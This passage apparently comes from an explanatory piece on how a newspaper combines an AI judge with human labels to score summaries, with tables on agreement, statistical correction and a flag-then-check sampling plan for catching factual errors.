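| Criterion | Measure | One person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Typical distance from the other two readers | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fluency | Typical distance from the other two readers | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Relevance | Typical distance from the other editor | 15 points | 16 points |
| Consistency | Planted errors caught | 60% | 85% |
| Consistency | Sound summaries rejected | 5% | 10% |

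With 50 planted errors, a 25-point gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the newspaper also compares these results with the adjudicated labels.

The pilot also shows whether correcting the model's average is worthwhile. Suppose the newspaper can afford 200 human labels per criterion. The table shows roughly how many labels those 200 would be worth with the simple correction. For the consistency criterion, a faulty summary counts as 1 and a sound one as 0, and 20% of the summaries are faulty.

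| Criterion | Spread of human labels | Spread of differences | Worth of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1.0 | 1.1 | 140 |
| Fluency | 0.5 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Relevance | 24 points | 16 points | 310 |
| Consistency | 0.40 | 0.33 | 220 |

The newspaper reports the human averages for coherence and fluency, because the correction would make those results worse. It uses the model's coherence scores only to choose a balanced sample of 200 summaries. Several readers share the work so that one strict reader can't lower the whole average. The newspaper does use the correction for relevance. Editors list the key facts for 200 articles, and the newspaper uses the difference between their scores and the model's to correct for the model ranking the importance of facts differently.

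The correction would gain very little on consistency, even though the model is much better than one person at catching errors. The newspaper can do better by using the model's flags to decide which summaries to check. If the model catches 85% of the 200 faulty summaries and wrongly rejects 10% of the 800 sound ones, it flags 170 + 80 = 250 summaries. Only 30 faulty summaries remain among the other 750.

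The newspaper therefore has people check all 250 flagged summaries and a random 150 of the others. To prevent anchoring, it mixes the two groups and hides the model's verdicts from the checkers. They see each claim beside the most relevant passage. Two people check each summary, and an adjudicator then reviews everything that they or the model flagged.

If the adjudicated labels are right, this finds the 170 faulty summaries among those flagged and about six, or 4%, among the 150 unflagged summaries checked. Applying that 4% to all 750 unflagged summaries gives an estimate of 30 faulty ones, which brings the total to 200, or 20% of all summaries. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. Checking 400 summaries chosen at random would take as much work, but would find only about 80 of the faulty ones and have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

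| Criterion | What the model does | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Helps to choose the sample | Score 200 summaries | Human average |
| Fluency | Nothing further | Score the same 200 | Human average |
| Relevance | Scores all 1,000 | Score 200 | Corrected average |
| Consistency | Flags about 250 | Check these and 150 others | List of errors and estimated error rate |

The 100 pilot summaries can count towards these totals if the newspaper decides, before looking at the pilot results, how many more to label. Otherwise, it is safer to use the pilot only to choose the method.

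Different pilot results would change the plan. For example, if the model's coherence scores correlated at 0.8 with the readers', correcting its average would be worthwhile. The newspaper would also need a new pilot if it replaced the judge with a newer model, which might be much stricter, as Sunkavalli found with essays.
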